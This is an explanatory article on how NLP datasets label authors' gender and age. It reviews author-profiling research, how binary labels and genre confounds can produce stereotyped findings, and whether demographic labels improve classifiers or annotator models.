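# Gender and age labels in language datasets: stereotyping risks and how to label people more carefully

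## What gender and age labels are and what they are used for

Gender and age labels in a language dataset record the gender, usually as male or female, and the age group of the person who wrote or spoke each text. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, use such datasets to train and test those systems. The labels are less straightforward than they look because "gender" and "age" can each stand for several different properties of a person, so two datasets with identical column headings may record different things.

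A record in a labelled dataset might look like this invented one:

| Text | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks Tom, but my brother already fixed the bike. | female | 25–34 |

A full dataset holds thousands or millions of such rows. If the gender field allows only two values, its entries are binary gender labels. The entry "25–34" is an age band, a range of ages that the compilers treat as one category.

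### Whose gender the label describes

The sentence in the record involves a writer, a man she is writing to and a brother she mentions, but the label records only the writer's gender. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) separated these roles as speaking *as*, speaking *to* and speaking *about* someone, and trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) for each. The roles were poor substitutes for one another. A classifier trained on the gender of speakers identified it with about 78% accuracy, averaged over masculine and feminine examples, but reached only 47% on the gender of the person spoken about. Dinan and colleagues criticize earlier methods based on lists of gendered words for mixing these roles.

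Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes with which other words must agree. French has a masculine word for bicycle, *vélo*, and a feminine one, *bicyclette*, and neither indicates the cyclist's gender. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) distinguish grammatical gender from lexical gender, which is part of the meaning of a word such as *mother*, and from referential gender, which a speaker expresses by calling a person *he*, *she* or *they*. None of these maps one-to-one onto a person's gender in social life. For instance, some men who perform in drag are called *she* on stage and *he* off it. People also infer gender from their expectations. Many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman, although no word in the sentence marks gender.

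### Sex, gender and age

Even when the label "female" clearly describes the writer, it does not specify which property of the writer it records. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a National Academies expert panel's report for the US National Institutes of Health, defines sex by a cluster of bodily traits: chromosomes, hormones, gonads, genitalia and secondary sex characteristics. The sex on a birth record is usually based only on a visual inspection of the genitalia, and in intersex people the traits do not all correspond to a single sex. Gender is a broader, social concept that includes gender identity (a core element of a person's sense of self), gender expression (how a person signals gender through behaviour and appearance) and the expectations a society attaches to sex traits. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex assigned at birth,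 while a cisgender person's corresponds to it. *Non-binary* describes people whose gender identity is not exclusively man or woman.

Instead of recording any of these directly, many datasets record perceived gender, the gender that somebody else took the writer to have. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues built an online game in which players guessed the sex and age of Dutch Twitter users from their tweets alone. One user wrote affectionate messages with text hearts, and 77% of 181 players guessed that the author was female. The researchers had recorded this user, a 16-year-old, as male. He mostly exchanged messages with female friends, and they suggest that he may have adapted his style to theirs. An annotator working only from those tweets would probably have entered "female".

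Everyday forms add to the confusion between sex and gender. Larson (2017) observed in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* that survey questions headed "Gender?" frequently offer "male" and "female", which are sex categories. The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) documents the same inconsistency in British official data. Its team reviewed 101 active UK surveys and found 71 questions on sex that offered only "female" and "male", and 13 that added answers such as "intersex", "non-binary" or "other". Some surveys used "gender" to mean sex.

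Official advisers disagree about which property a form should record by default. The National Academies panel recommended gender, with sex reserved for cases where bodily traits matter. A review commissioned by the British government recommended that any question on sex ask for sex at birth, with "male" and "female" as the only answers, according to *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (Times Higher Education, 2025). The review also urged public bodies to collect gender identity separately. Both sets of advice treat sex and gender identity as distinct, so under either one, a column that could mean sex or gender identity is a defective measurement.

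Like gender, age can be defined in several ways, though its definition is less disputed. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of age, following the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert. Chronological age is the number of years since birth, biological age is physical maturity, and social age depends on life events. Of two 19-year-olds, one may be a student living with her parents while the other works full time and has a child. Their social ages differ, and their chronological age cannot explain any difference in their language. Most computational studies have nevertheless used chronological age, usually divided into bands.

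### What the labels are for

The oldest common use of these labels is prediction. In author profiling, a system takes a text by an unknown person and outputs that person's probable gender or age. To build one, developers collect texts labeled with the writer's gender or age and train a model to predict those labels from features whose frequency differs between the groups. They then apply the model to new texts.

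Developers can also use the label as one of a system's inputs, to adapt the system to the person using it. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that used differences between male and female writers to improve sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and cyberbullying detection.

The remaining use is disaggregated evaluation, which means checking whether a system works equally well for everyone. Suppose a system is correct for 90% of test users, of whom 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B. If it is correct for 95% of group A, it must be correct for only 70% of group B, because 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90. Finding that gap requires knowing who belongs to which group. Larson's paper advises researchers to avoid gender as a variable unless they need it, and a reviewer worried that this advice might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson agreed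 that such checks are worthwhile and answered that gender is a necessary category for them.

### Two kinds of harm

Work on bias in NLP commonly separates representational from allocational harm, a distinction that *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) traces to a 2017 framework by Kate Crawford. A system causes representational harm when it stereotypes or demeans members of a group, or leaves them out. It causes allocational harm when it unjustly withholds resources or opportunities from them, such as a service or a job opening.

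Cao and Daumé give an example of each kind of harm from systems that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. A grammar checker may repeatedly flag the pronouns *ze* and *hir* as mistakes when an author uses them in hir own third-person autobiography. This is a representational harm because the software marks a correct description of the author as an error. Their example of allocational harm is a program that extracts work experience from résumés. If the program is built on the assumption that a person's pronouns never change, it may miss the earlier jobs of a candidate who has transitioned, and he may lose the position as a result. Both examples are hypothetical, but each follows from a specific assumption that a developer could build in without noticing.

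The risks of a label depend largely on how it is used. A profiling system assigns a gender to someone who may never have stated one. If it has only two possible outputs, it misgenders every non-binary writer it labels, however high its measured accuracy. Even a correct guess can expose something the writer had kept private. When a label is used as an input, it can cause problems even if it is correct. For example, a system that has learned that women in its training data wrote more enthusiastic reviews might discount a particular woman's sincere praise. If the output then affects what she is offered, the harm is allocational.

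Evaluation carries less of this kind of risk because the label need not change what any individual user receives. But comparing only men and women cannot show that a system fails non-binary people. The stored labels also remain sensitive. The National Academies panel warns that identifying someone as a member of a sexual or gender minority may put that person at risk, and says respondents should always be able to withhold this information.

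### Where the practice came from

Predicting an author's gender became an established computing task in the early 2000s. In *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (2002), the computer scientists Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni set out to classify formal writing, in which some earlier scholars had expected no difference between men and women. They approached gender as a problem in sorting texts. In an earlier message forwarded to a linguistics mailing list, Koppel wrote that the group was "not quite up on the gender literature" and asked for pointers to similar studies.

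The study used 566 documents from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. Each sub-genre had equal numbers of documents by male and female authors, so guessing would be right half the time. The study represented each document by the frequencies of 1,081 features: 405 function words (such as *the*, *for* and *with*) and 676 parts of speech, punctuation marks and short sequences of them. The program learned a weight *w* for each feature's frequency *x*, added up the products *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and classified a text as female-authored if the total passed a threshold. After each mistake in training, it adjusted the weights, making the largest changes for features prominent in the misclassified text.

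On documents held out from training, the program was right 77.3% of the time. Using separate models raised accuracy to 79.5% for fiction and 82.6% for non-fiction. Koppel and colleagues took this as convincing evidence of a difference between male and female writing styles in modern English books and articles, but the program had not found one style that marks women's or men's writing everywhere. A model trained on fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction, and vice versa. In fiction, men used *the* 520 times per 10,000 words and women 418 times, while in non-fiction the rates were almost the same, at 611 and 614. The word *she*, one of the strongest signs of a female novelist, appeared about twice as often in women's fiction as in men's, which reflects whom the books are about as well as how their authors write.

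The paper describes the documents as "labeled" for author gender but, as Larson later pointed out, does not indicate how they were labelled. The British National Corpus' *BNC User Reference Guide* partly explains this. Compilers recorded details of authors only where these were readily available, for example on a book's dust-wrapper, and entered "unknown" in the "sex of author" field where they could not reliably determine sex from the name. Author sex is unknown for half of the 3,141 written texts, and author age for 80%. Koppel and colleagues' gender labels were therefore, at least in large part, the compilers' inferences about sex from authors' names.

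A decade later, in 2013, author profiling got its own competition at PAN, a series of shared tasks in which research teams analyse the same texts and compare results. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) required programs to take a document in English or Spanish and label its author's gender as "male" or "female" and age as "10s", "20s" or "30s". These bands covered ages 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, as in an earlier study of blogs associated with the Blog Authorship Corpus. The organisers expected applications in forensics, security and marketing. For example, an investigator might want a profile of the person behind a harassing message, and a company might want to know who likes its products. They also included texts by adults posing as minors, among them lines of chat from sexual predators.

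*Overview of the author profiling task at PAN 2013* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2013) reports that twenty-one teams took part. The best program got both gender and age right for 39% of the English authors. The baseline was 16.5%, close to the one-in-six chance of guessing correctly among two genders and three age bands. *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014) describes the next round, for which the organisers added Twitter posts, hotel reviews and a new set of blogs. They also replaced the three age bands with five that ran without gaps from 18 upwards. They kept the two gender values and balanced the authors so that half were male and half female.

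## How sorting writers into two genders can produce stereotypes

Gender labels in a dataset can lead to stereotypes through a series of steps, most of which are ordinary research practice. A researcher divides a collection of texts into those by women and those by men, compares the averages and finds, for example, that the women used more pronouns. A classifier trained on the same division then identifies the gender of new writers much more often than chance would. This success seems to confirm that women and men are two naturally distinct kinds of writer. Finally, somebody applies the averages to individuals. A program labels an anonymous author "female" because the text has many pronouns, or a critic expects a novel to be about feelings because a woman wrote it.

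The conclusion of this sequence can be wrong even if every measurement in it is correct. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017), in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, warn that it encourages essentialism, which means treating differences between groups as fixed, inborn qualities of all their members. They point out that an algorithm may find the differences, but the researcher chose the two groups, and high accuracy does not show that the choice was a good one. A classifier could perhaps learn to separate dog owners from cat owners by their posts, but few people would conclude that they are two natural kinds of writer. People are more likely to draw that conclusion about men and women because many already believe it.

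Koolen and van Cranenburgh also draw on the psychologists Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick, who argue that a stereotype can do harm even if it is accurate on average, because people use it to discriminate against individuals. People can also start to treat expectations as rules, so that they see a woman who writes bluntly as writing wrongly.

### Word use in 401 Dutch-language novels

Koolen and van Cranenburgh analysed 401 Dutch-language novels from 2007–2012, all bestsellers or library favourites, to show how easily standard methods produce stereotyped results. The collection looked suitable for comparing genders because it contained only fiction and had nearly equal shares of books by women (48.9%) and men (47.6%). The rest were by mixed pairs or writers of unknown gender. The researchers used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words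 that appear in each of its word lists.

Of 66 word categories, 48 differed significantly between women's and men's novels after a correction for the number of tests. Most of the large differences matched familiar stereotypes. Women's novels had more words for emotions, social life, the home and the body, while men's had more numbers and more words about work. One exception was words for thought processes, such as *cause* and *know*, which women used more, although people tend to associate reasoned decision-making with men. The stereotyped pattern remained when the researchers looked only at suspense and general fiction, so it was not simply due to the romantic novels, nearly all of which were by women.

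The table shows some of the categories. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual novels vary. It is positive where women's novels scored higher. For pronouns, the averages are 2.44 percentage points apart and the standard deviation is about 2 points, so *d* is 1.22. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

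| Word category | Women's novels (% of words) | Men's novels (% of words) | *d* | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 12.58 | 10.14 | 1.22 | 54% |
| Emotion | 2.84 | 2.35 | 1.12 | 58% |
| Articles | 8.48 | 9.71 | −1.08 | 59% |
| Numbers | 0.61 | 0.79 | −0.86 | 67% |
| Occupation | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.75 | 71% |
| Thought processes | 5.51 | 5.03 | 0.69 | 73% |
| Home | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 78% |
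| Money | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.12 | 95% |

The last column can be calculated from *d* if the scores in each group form a normal distribution (a bell curve) and both curves are equally wide. The curves then cross halfway between their averages, |*d*|/2 standard deviations from each. The area they share consists of two tails, one from each curve, that extend past the crossing point. Each tail has an area of Φ(−|*d*|/2), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its average, so the overlap is 2Φ(−|*d*|/2). For pronouns this is 2Φ(−0.61), or about 54%. At *d* = 0.5, a medium effect, it is about 80%.

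Even with the very large difference in pronouns, the two distributions overlap by more than half. Someone who guessed an author's gender from the pronoun rate alone, using the best possible cut-off, would be right about 73% of the time.

A classifier can do much better by adding up many weak clues. If it uses 20 independent features, each with *d* = 0.5, their combined separation is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24 standard deviations, which allows about 87% accuracy. Yet 40% of women fall on the men's side of the midpoint on any one feature, so the average woman is on the men's side for 8 of the 20. Real features are not independent, and a real classifier needs more of them, but it can still be highly accurate when most women lack many of the supposedly female traits.

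### Genre, translation and readership

The two sets of novels differed in more than author gender. Koolen and van Cranenburgh found several possible confounders, which are other differences between the groups that could produce an apparent gender difference. In general fiction, more of the men's books were originally Dutch and more of the women's were translations, so features of translated prose could be mistaken for features of women's prose. Suspense included the Dutch "literary thriller", a subgenre with its own content and style whose authors are typically women. Readership also differed, and authors may adapt their books to their likely readers. In a 2013 survey of about 14,000 people, men barely read the female authors in the collection, while women read authors of both genders.

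The researchers therefore assembled a second collection of 50 novels, all literary fiction originally written in Dutch and nominated for two leading literary prizes. Women had written 24. The researchers counted the other 26 as written by men, including one that a transgender man had published before his transition.

Among the nominees, the differences in occupation and anger words nearly vanished (*d* below 0.1, or an overlap of at least 96%). Most other differences shrank slightly, but five grew, including those for positive emotions and thought processes. For body words, the averages were close, but the men varied more. Some men used these words less than the women did and a similar number used them more, which a comparison of averages would not have shown.

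None of the differences among the nominees was statistically significant, but 50 novels are too few to rule out real differences. With groups of 24 and 26, an observed *d* has to reach about 0.76 to be significant at the 1% level, before any correction for multiple tests. The gap in occupation words in the larger collection was 0.75, which would have fallen just short. Each estimate also has a margin of error of more than 0.5 in either direction. Some differences nearly disappeared among the nominees, which is consistent with genre or translation having caused them but does not prove it.

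Koolen and van Cranenburgh also trained a classifier on the larger collection and tested it on both. They scored it by F1, a measure that falls both when the classifier wrongly assigns texts to a gender and when it misses texts that belong there. Averaged over women and men, F1 was 82.9 out of 100 on unseen novels from the larger collection and 70.6 on the novels nominated for a literary prize. Among the nominees, the classifier labeled 12 of the 24 novels by women as men's, but only 2 of the 26 novels by men as women's.

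Accuracy may have dropped because the program had partly learned to recognise the popular genres in which many of the women in its training data wrote. But classifiers commonly lose accuracy on texts unlike those they learned from, as Koppel and colleagues' classifier did when they moved it between fiction and non-fiction. The drop alone therefore cannot show that the nominated women and men wrote more alike.

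An earlier study, *Gender and genre variation in weblogs* (Herring and Paolillo, 2006), tested genre more directly. It used 127 blog entries, split almost evenly between women and men and between two genres: diary entries about the writer's own life and "filter" entries commenting on outside events. Herring and Paolillo counted words that Koppel and colleagues' work had linked to women, such as personal pronouns, and to men, such as *the* and numbers. Diaries contained more of the supposedly female words and filters more of the supposedly male ones, whether women or men wrote them. With genre held constant, author gender had no significant overall effect on either set of words. A few individual words still differed by gender, but nearly as often in the unexpected direction. For instance, men used *you* more, although it was supposed to be a female marker.

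Suppose, using invented figures, that diary entries contain 6 first-person pronouns per 100 words and filter entries contain 2, regardless of who writes them. If 70% of women's entries and 30% of men's are diaries, and the rest are filters, women average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and men average 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2. A dataset that mixes the genres would show women using these pronouns 50% more often, even though women and men use them at the same rate within each genre.

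Where speech is recorded can mislead in the same way. Koolen and van Cranenburgh cite the linguist Paul Baker's analysis of the spoken part of the British National Corpus, which found that compilers were more likely to have recorded women at home and men at work. Some apparent differences between women's and men's speech may therefore be differences between how people speak at home and at work.

Gender can still matter when genre accounts for a difference between men's and women's writing, because gender can influence which genre a person writes in. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (Johnson, 2025) used a collection in which men had written only 2 of 208 romance novels, although drawing the romances from an Amazon bestseller list may exaggerate the imbalance. Controlling for genre removes the influence of whatever leads women towards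 romance and men away from it, such as personal taste or publishers' expectations. It is therefore appropriate for testing whether women have a distinctive style, but not for measuring how women's published work differs from men's overall. Researchers begin to stereotype when they describe that overall difference as a difference in style.

### Many styles instead of two

A comparison that controls for genre still sorts writers into two genders. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) asked what they would find if they didn't start from that division. They collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American Twitter users and inferred each user's gender from their first name, using US government records of how many women and men have each name.

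They first used the conventional method, a classifier based on the 10,000 most frequent words. It identified the recorded gender with 88% accuracy, and most of the words that helped it were expected. Women used more emoticons and emotion words, while men used more swear words and more names of teams, products and famous people.

The researchers then took equal numbers of women and men and grouped them by vocabulary alone, ignoring the gender labels. Their algorithm assigned users at random to 20 groups, calculated each group's average word use, moved every user to the group with the closest average, and repeated the last two steps until the groups stopped changing.

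Gender still mattered, since 14 of the 17 groups with at least 100 members were at least 60% female or 60% male. But several groups reversed the overall pattern for their majority gender. Women overall used slightly fewer standard dictionary words than men (74.2 per 100 words, against 74.9), but the most heavily female group, which was 90% women and favoured words such as *hubs* (for *husband*), *recipe* and *giveaway*, used 75.6. Men overall used more taboo words than women, but four mostly male groups, with vocabularies centred on software, sport, politics and marketing, used fewer than women overall.

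Men seemed to use more names because of the topics they tweeted about. The women in the mostly male sports, politics and technology groups mentioned names about as often as the men in those groups, and well above the average rate for men. Bamman and colleagues think the overall difference more likely arose because men tweeted more often about hobbies and careers that involve many names. A researcher who had seen only the overall figures might instead have concluded, as some earlier work had suggested, that men prefer to convey information and women prefer to relate to people.

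The mostly female groups contained 1,242 men, and the mostly male groups contained 1,052 women. These people's language was related to their social ties rather than random, though a conventional study would treat them as errors to reduce. On average, 58% of a woman's regular contacts in the dataset were female. The figure was 77% among the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most typically female, and 40% among the tenth it rated least typically female. Men showed a similar pattern. The correlation does not show whether people adapt their language to their friends or choose friends who write as they do.

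Bamman and colleagues conclude that an analysis built on two genders becomes "a house of mirrors", because it can only find evidence for the opposition between women and men that it assumed. It can show that one gender uses a word more than the other, but it cannot show whether writers would be better described in some other way.

The reasoning becomes even more circular when stereotypes help decide who enters the dataset. Larson applies this objection to a 2010 study by Delip Rao and colleagues, who looked for male and female Twitter users by starting from accounts for sororities, fraternities, and men's and women's hygiene products, then trained a program to predict gender from tweets. People connected to such accounts may be unusually conventional in how they express gender, so a program that separates them well may do worse on other people.

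Bamman and colleagues chose to start with 20 clusters, and a different number would have produced different groups, so their clusters are no more natural a way to divide people than two genders are. They also inferred only binary gender labels, so the study could not show how non-binary people write. It does show that a classifier can predict gender with 88% accuracy even when women and men each write in many different styles.

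### Applying averages to individuals

People who differ from the average matter most when a system labels one person at a time. A guessing game that Nguyen and colleagues built for Dutch Twitter gives an idea of how many such people there are. After discarding implausible entries, the researchers had 41,989 guesses about 200 users, or about 210 per user. For 84% of users, most players guessed the recorded sex correctly. Regular players averaged 71% on their own, and a computer model given the same 20 to 40 tweets per user scored 69%.

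For 21 of the 200 users (10.5%), both the majority and the model were wrong. A better algorithm might not help much in these cases. If hundreds of readers and a program make the same mistake, the tweets probably resemble what people expect from the other sex.

The guesses also did not divide users into two clear groups. The share of players who guessed "male" ranged from almost none to almost all, with many users in between and considerable overlap between recorded men and women. Nearly all players (96%) correctly guessed the gender of a 15-year-old girl who wrote to her girlfriends with hearts and stretched-out words, but only 46% did so for a 40-year-old woman who joked that she and the Dutch cabinet had both fallen flat on their faces.

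Nguyen and colleagues treat this range as a continuum of perceived gender. It measures the players' expectations as much as the users' language. The researchers did not ask the users how they identified, so the range does not measure gender identity.

Age showed a similar problem. The average guess for each user was off by 4.8 years. Players tended to guess too high for the youngest users and too low for older ones. The underestimates began with users in their late twenties and grew with age.

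Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the reason is pressure to conform at work. Sociolinguists have found that this pressure leads people between 30 and 55 to use the most standard language, which would leave few clues to distinguish a 35-year-old from a 50-year-old. Uncertainty may also have contributed. An unsure player does best to guess near the middle of the range, and this game rewarded low guesses because 121 of its 200 users were under 20 and only 32 were 40 or older. Whatever the cause, a profiler that treats informal language as a sign of youth will misjudge the age of a 55-year-old who writes playfully.

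Herring and Paolillo tested the Gender Genie, a public website meant as entertainment that used a version of Koppel and colleagues' method to guess a writer's gender from pasted text. They gave it 66 of their blog entries, and it identified the correct gender for 45.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. When they read its answers as guesses about genre, with "female" meaning diary and "male" meaning filter, 61% were correct.

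Mistakes can do more harm when police profile the writers of anonymous threats. In *Too good to be true?*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) warn that a wrong profile could lead to the arrest of an innocent person or help the real author escape. They asked 789 British adults to write an abusive message to a politician they disliked. Women and men differed significantly in their use of several categories of words, including pronouns (*d* = 0.47). But the best classifier was right only 70% of the time, and a program that always answered "male" would have been right 64% of the time, because 64% of the participants were men. The texts averaged only about 120 words, and longer ones might have allowed better predictions.

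### The case for studying average differences

These findings are compatible with real average differences between men's and women's writing. Even Bamman and colleagues call the statistical relationships between words and gender "real", and their classifier could not have reached 88% accuracy without them. Recent work on fiction also finds such relationships, though sometimes narrow ones. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) examined how novelists describe their characters' bodies, using predicted ratings of how strongly readers would associate each description with men or women. Male and female novelists described female characters similarly but differed in how many feminine associations they included in descriptions of male characters.

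A stronger reason to keep gender in the analysis is that people treat writers differently because of it. Koolen and van Cranenburgh state explicitly that they do not recommend abandoning such research. They note that novels by women are less likely to receive reviews or win literary awards, and that women made up only 26.2% of the nominees for the two Dutch prizes, an imbalance that researchers can detect only with gender labels.

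Johnson used gender labels to look for a subtler inequality. She compared 661 science fiction, mystery and romance novels with 191 novels that had won or been shortlisted for literary prizes, and modelled the probability *P* that a book belonged to the prize group. With a single feature *X*, such as average word length, the model would be:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bG* + *cX* + *g*(*G* × *X*)

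Here *G* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data. The effect of the feature is *c* for men and *c* + *g* for women. If *g* is zero, the feature is equally related to prestige for both. For word length, *g* was not zero, and longer words went with a higher probability of literary status for women and a lower one for men.

Johnson suggests that critics may judge women's prose more superficially, so that women gain more from visibly elevated language. But the data do not include judges' reasons, and women and men may have submitted different kinds of books. Author gender on its own had no statistically significant effect. Johnson also acknowledges that the labels are binary and record perceived gender, so an author with a misleading pen name may be mislabeled. Perceived gender may still be more relevant than identity in a study of how the literary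 world treats authors, since juries and reviewers respond to the name on the cover.

This use of gender labels avoids essentialism because researchers look for what explains a difference between women and men, partly in how others respond to them, rather than treating gender as the explanation for how someone writes.

### From reported differences to stereotyped beliefs

Researchers can encourage stereotypes by what they choose to report. In one example from Koolen and van Cranenburgh, researchers studying nineteenth-century novels illustrated their results with only the topics that matched gender stereotypes, although these were a small part of what they had found. When Koolen and van Cranenburgh ranked 50 topics in their own data by the gap between male and female nominees, the top five included "military" for men and "settling down" for women. But a list of the largest gaps shows only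 where the two groups differ most. Another stereotyped topic, "looks and parties", was among the five with the smallest gaps.

Even when a researcher reports a difference accurately, the type of chart can also lead readers to believe that two groups are further apart than they are. In an experiment in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, participants judged how similar two groups were from graphs of the same difference. At *d* = 0.5, where the true overlap is about 80%, people who saw two overlapping curves put the similarity at 78% on average, compared with 65% for those who saw bar charts and 57% for those who saw histograms.

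Evidence that such impressions turn into stereotypes is less direct. *The Gendered Toy Choice (GTC)*, a paper on how parents treat girls and boys, summarises several studies in which people who saw women and men as biologically different kinds were more likely to endorse gender stereotypes. These studies show associations, so the stereotypes may have come first.

Experiments that prompt people to think about gender have given mixed results. *Gender difference in self-reported empathy* describes a pilot study of 40 people. Women rated themselves more empathetic than men did when the researcher called the questionnaire a test of empathy, but not when she called it a test of social skills. A later study with a similar design did not reproduce the result.

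None of these experiments showed people a gender classifier's results and then measured their beliefs about women and men. It is plausible that reading about stereotyped averages makes people more prone to stereotyping, but this is still largely an inference from research on charts and on essentialist beliefs. The evidence is much stronger that sorting writers into two genders can produce such averages from differences in genre, and that systems built on those averages misjudge many individuals.

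## Deciding whether to record gender or age at all

Leaving gender and age out of a dataset avoids many of the misjudgements described above, but it also makes it harder to find out whether a system works worse for women or for older people. The decision therefore depends on what the labels are for. Larson proposed four guidelines for researchers who are considering gender as a variable:

1. State the theory of gender behind the research question.
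2. Use gender only if the question cannot be answered without it.
3. Explain how each person or text got its category.
4. Respect the difficulties people may have in stating their own gender.

Stating a theory can be as simple as saying what "gender" measures in the study. Sometimes gender turns out to be the wrong variable. In Larson's example, a marketer looking for independent, athletic customers could select people by those traits and ignore their gender. Questionnaires for such traits can have stereotypes built in, however. The 1974 Bem Sex Role Inventory counts independence and athleticism as masculine, and a 1997 review found that women's "masculinity" scores on it had risen steadily over 15 years.

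The second guideline addresses the habit of asking about gender because it is easy, then wondering whether women and men responded differently. Larson advises not asking in the first place. This also reduces the risk of false positives, since a study that compares women and men on 20 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference even if none exists (1 − 0.95²⁰).

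The other two guidelines apply once a researcher has decided to use gender. In an earlier study, Larson let participants type their gender into an open box and received eight labels. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", and a similar set as "Gender M", to show readers that the researcher had made the categories. Larson acknowledges that the result was still binary, but readers could see how it came about.

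### Checking for bias

The reviewer had reason to fear that the second guideline would discourage checks for bias. Larson's reply, that such checks make gender necessary, works for a team that plans a check and can follow the other guidelines from the start. But a team that doesn't suspect bias won't collect the labels, so it may never notice a problem.

A team that doesn't record gender or age could miss errors like those found in authorship attribution. These programs compare an anonymous text with writing by a set of suspects and pick the most likely author. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested one on Reddit users who had publicly displayed their gender, birth year or native language. The program was about equally accurate for every group as long as the true author was among the suspects. But when the researchers removed the true author, so that any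 answer was a false accusation, it tended to pick someone from the same demographic group as the author, which overall accuracy would not have revealed.

A team can keep this ability without labelling everyone. It can recruit volunteers for a separate test set, ask only them for their gender and age, and leave the labels out of the training data and customer records.

### Whether labels make systems more accurate

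Developers also collect gender and age hoping that information about the writer will help a program interpret the text. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, tested this with reviews from the consumer website Trustpilot in five countries. Hovy trained one classifier on women's reviews, one on men's and one on a mixture, then compared the mixed classifier with the one that matched each reviewer's gender. The study repeated this for age, with reviewers under 35 and over 45. The classifiers had to judge whether a review was positive, neutral or negative, identify its topic, and predict the reviewer's age group if they were split by gender, or gender if they were split by age.

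The matching classifiers scored higher in 23 of 30 comparisons, but the gains were small. Averaged over the five countries, they ranged from 0.04 to 0.55 F1 points on a 100-point scale. Eight gains were statistically significant, as was one loss, in which using age lowered the score for identifying the topics of German reviews from 56.9 to 55.4. Hovy had guessed some missing genders from first names, and mistakes in those guesses may have made the benefit look smaller than it was.

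Language models that learn from large amounts of general text before developers adapt them to a task have since replaced classifiers of this kind. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests with one such model, BERT. They trained a multilingual version further on Trustpilot reviews, teaching it to fill in hidden words and to predict each reviewer's gender or age group. Training with gender labels raised the average score for judging sentiment by 1.6 points.

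Extra training on reviews also teaches a model how people write reviews and improves how well it handles the languages involved. Hung and colleagues therefore trained another copy on the same reviews without the labels. They also repeated the experiment with models built for a single language, which had less left to learn about that language. The table shows sentiment F1, averaged over the five countries, for one of their two ways of using the labels.

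| Starting model | Label | No extra training | Reviews only | Reviews and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Gender | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | Age | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Single-language | Gender | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Single-language | Age | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

In the multilingual model, 1.0 of the 1.6 points came from the reviews alone. In the single-language models, adding gender labels to the reviews gained a statistically insignificant 0.5 points, while adding age labels lost 1.1. Hung and colleagues conclude that demographic information had a negligible effect, although their analysis of all the experiments together suggested some gain from gender and none from age. They tested only BERT-like models, and only on reviews from five Western countries. Still, their results make accuracy a weak reason to ask every reviewer's gender, since unlabelled reviews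 provided most of the benefit.

### Labels for the people who rate texts

Some datasets also record the gender and age of annotators, the people whose ratings a program learns from. Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and developers have hoped that these labels would explain why.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), a study led by Matthias Orlikowski, takes its title from the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. It used 5,002 people's ratings of whether online comments were toxic, 111,780 ratings in total. The basic program had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. The researchers added components shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. These did not significantly improve the program's predictions, and did no better than components for randomly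 assigned groups.

Gender and age labels may add little to a program's predictions of how someone will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with the language model Llama 3 and 147,648 ratings from five datasets. For annotators who were also in the training data, adding gender, age, race and education improved predictions somewhat, but adding an arbitrary ID number, which links each person's ratings, improved them much more. For new annotators, the labels made almost no difference.

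The labels helped mainly with annotators whose combination of gender, age, race and education was unique in the test data, so that it worked like an ID number. There was no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. This also shows a privacy risk, since four ordinary labels can be enough to single out one person in a dataset.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), however, found in *When the Majority is Wrong* that demographic information helped to predict ratings, although asking people about their experiences online greatly reduced the need for it. A project that expects harassment to affect how people rate insults could therefore ask about harassment instead of gender.

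*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) helps to explain the mixed results. Cai and Zafarani divided a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 ways. Demographic labels tended to help most when annotators had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. How the program used the labels also mattered. In a favourable case, real labels raised AUC, a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled labels lowered it slightly. In two other cases, the real labels changed almost nothing. Cai and Zafarani advise against assuming that demographic information is useful by default.

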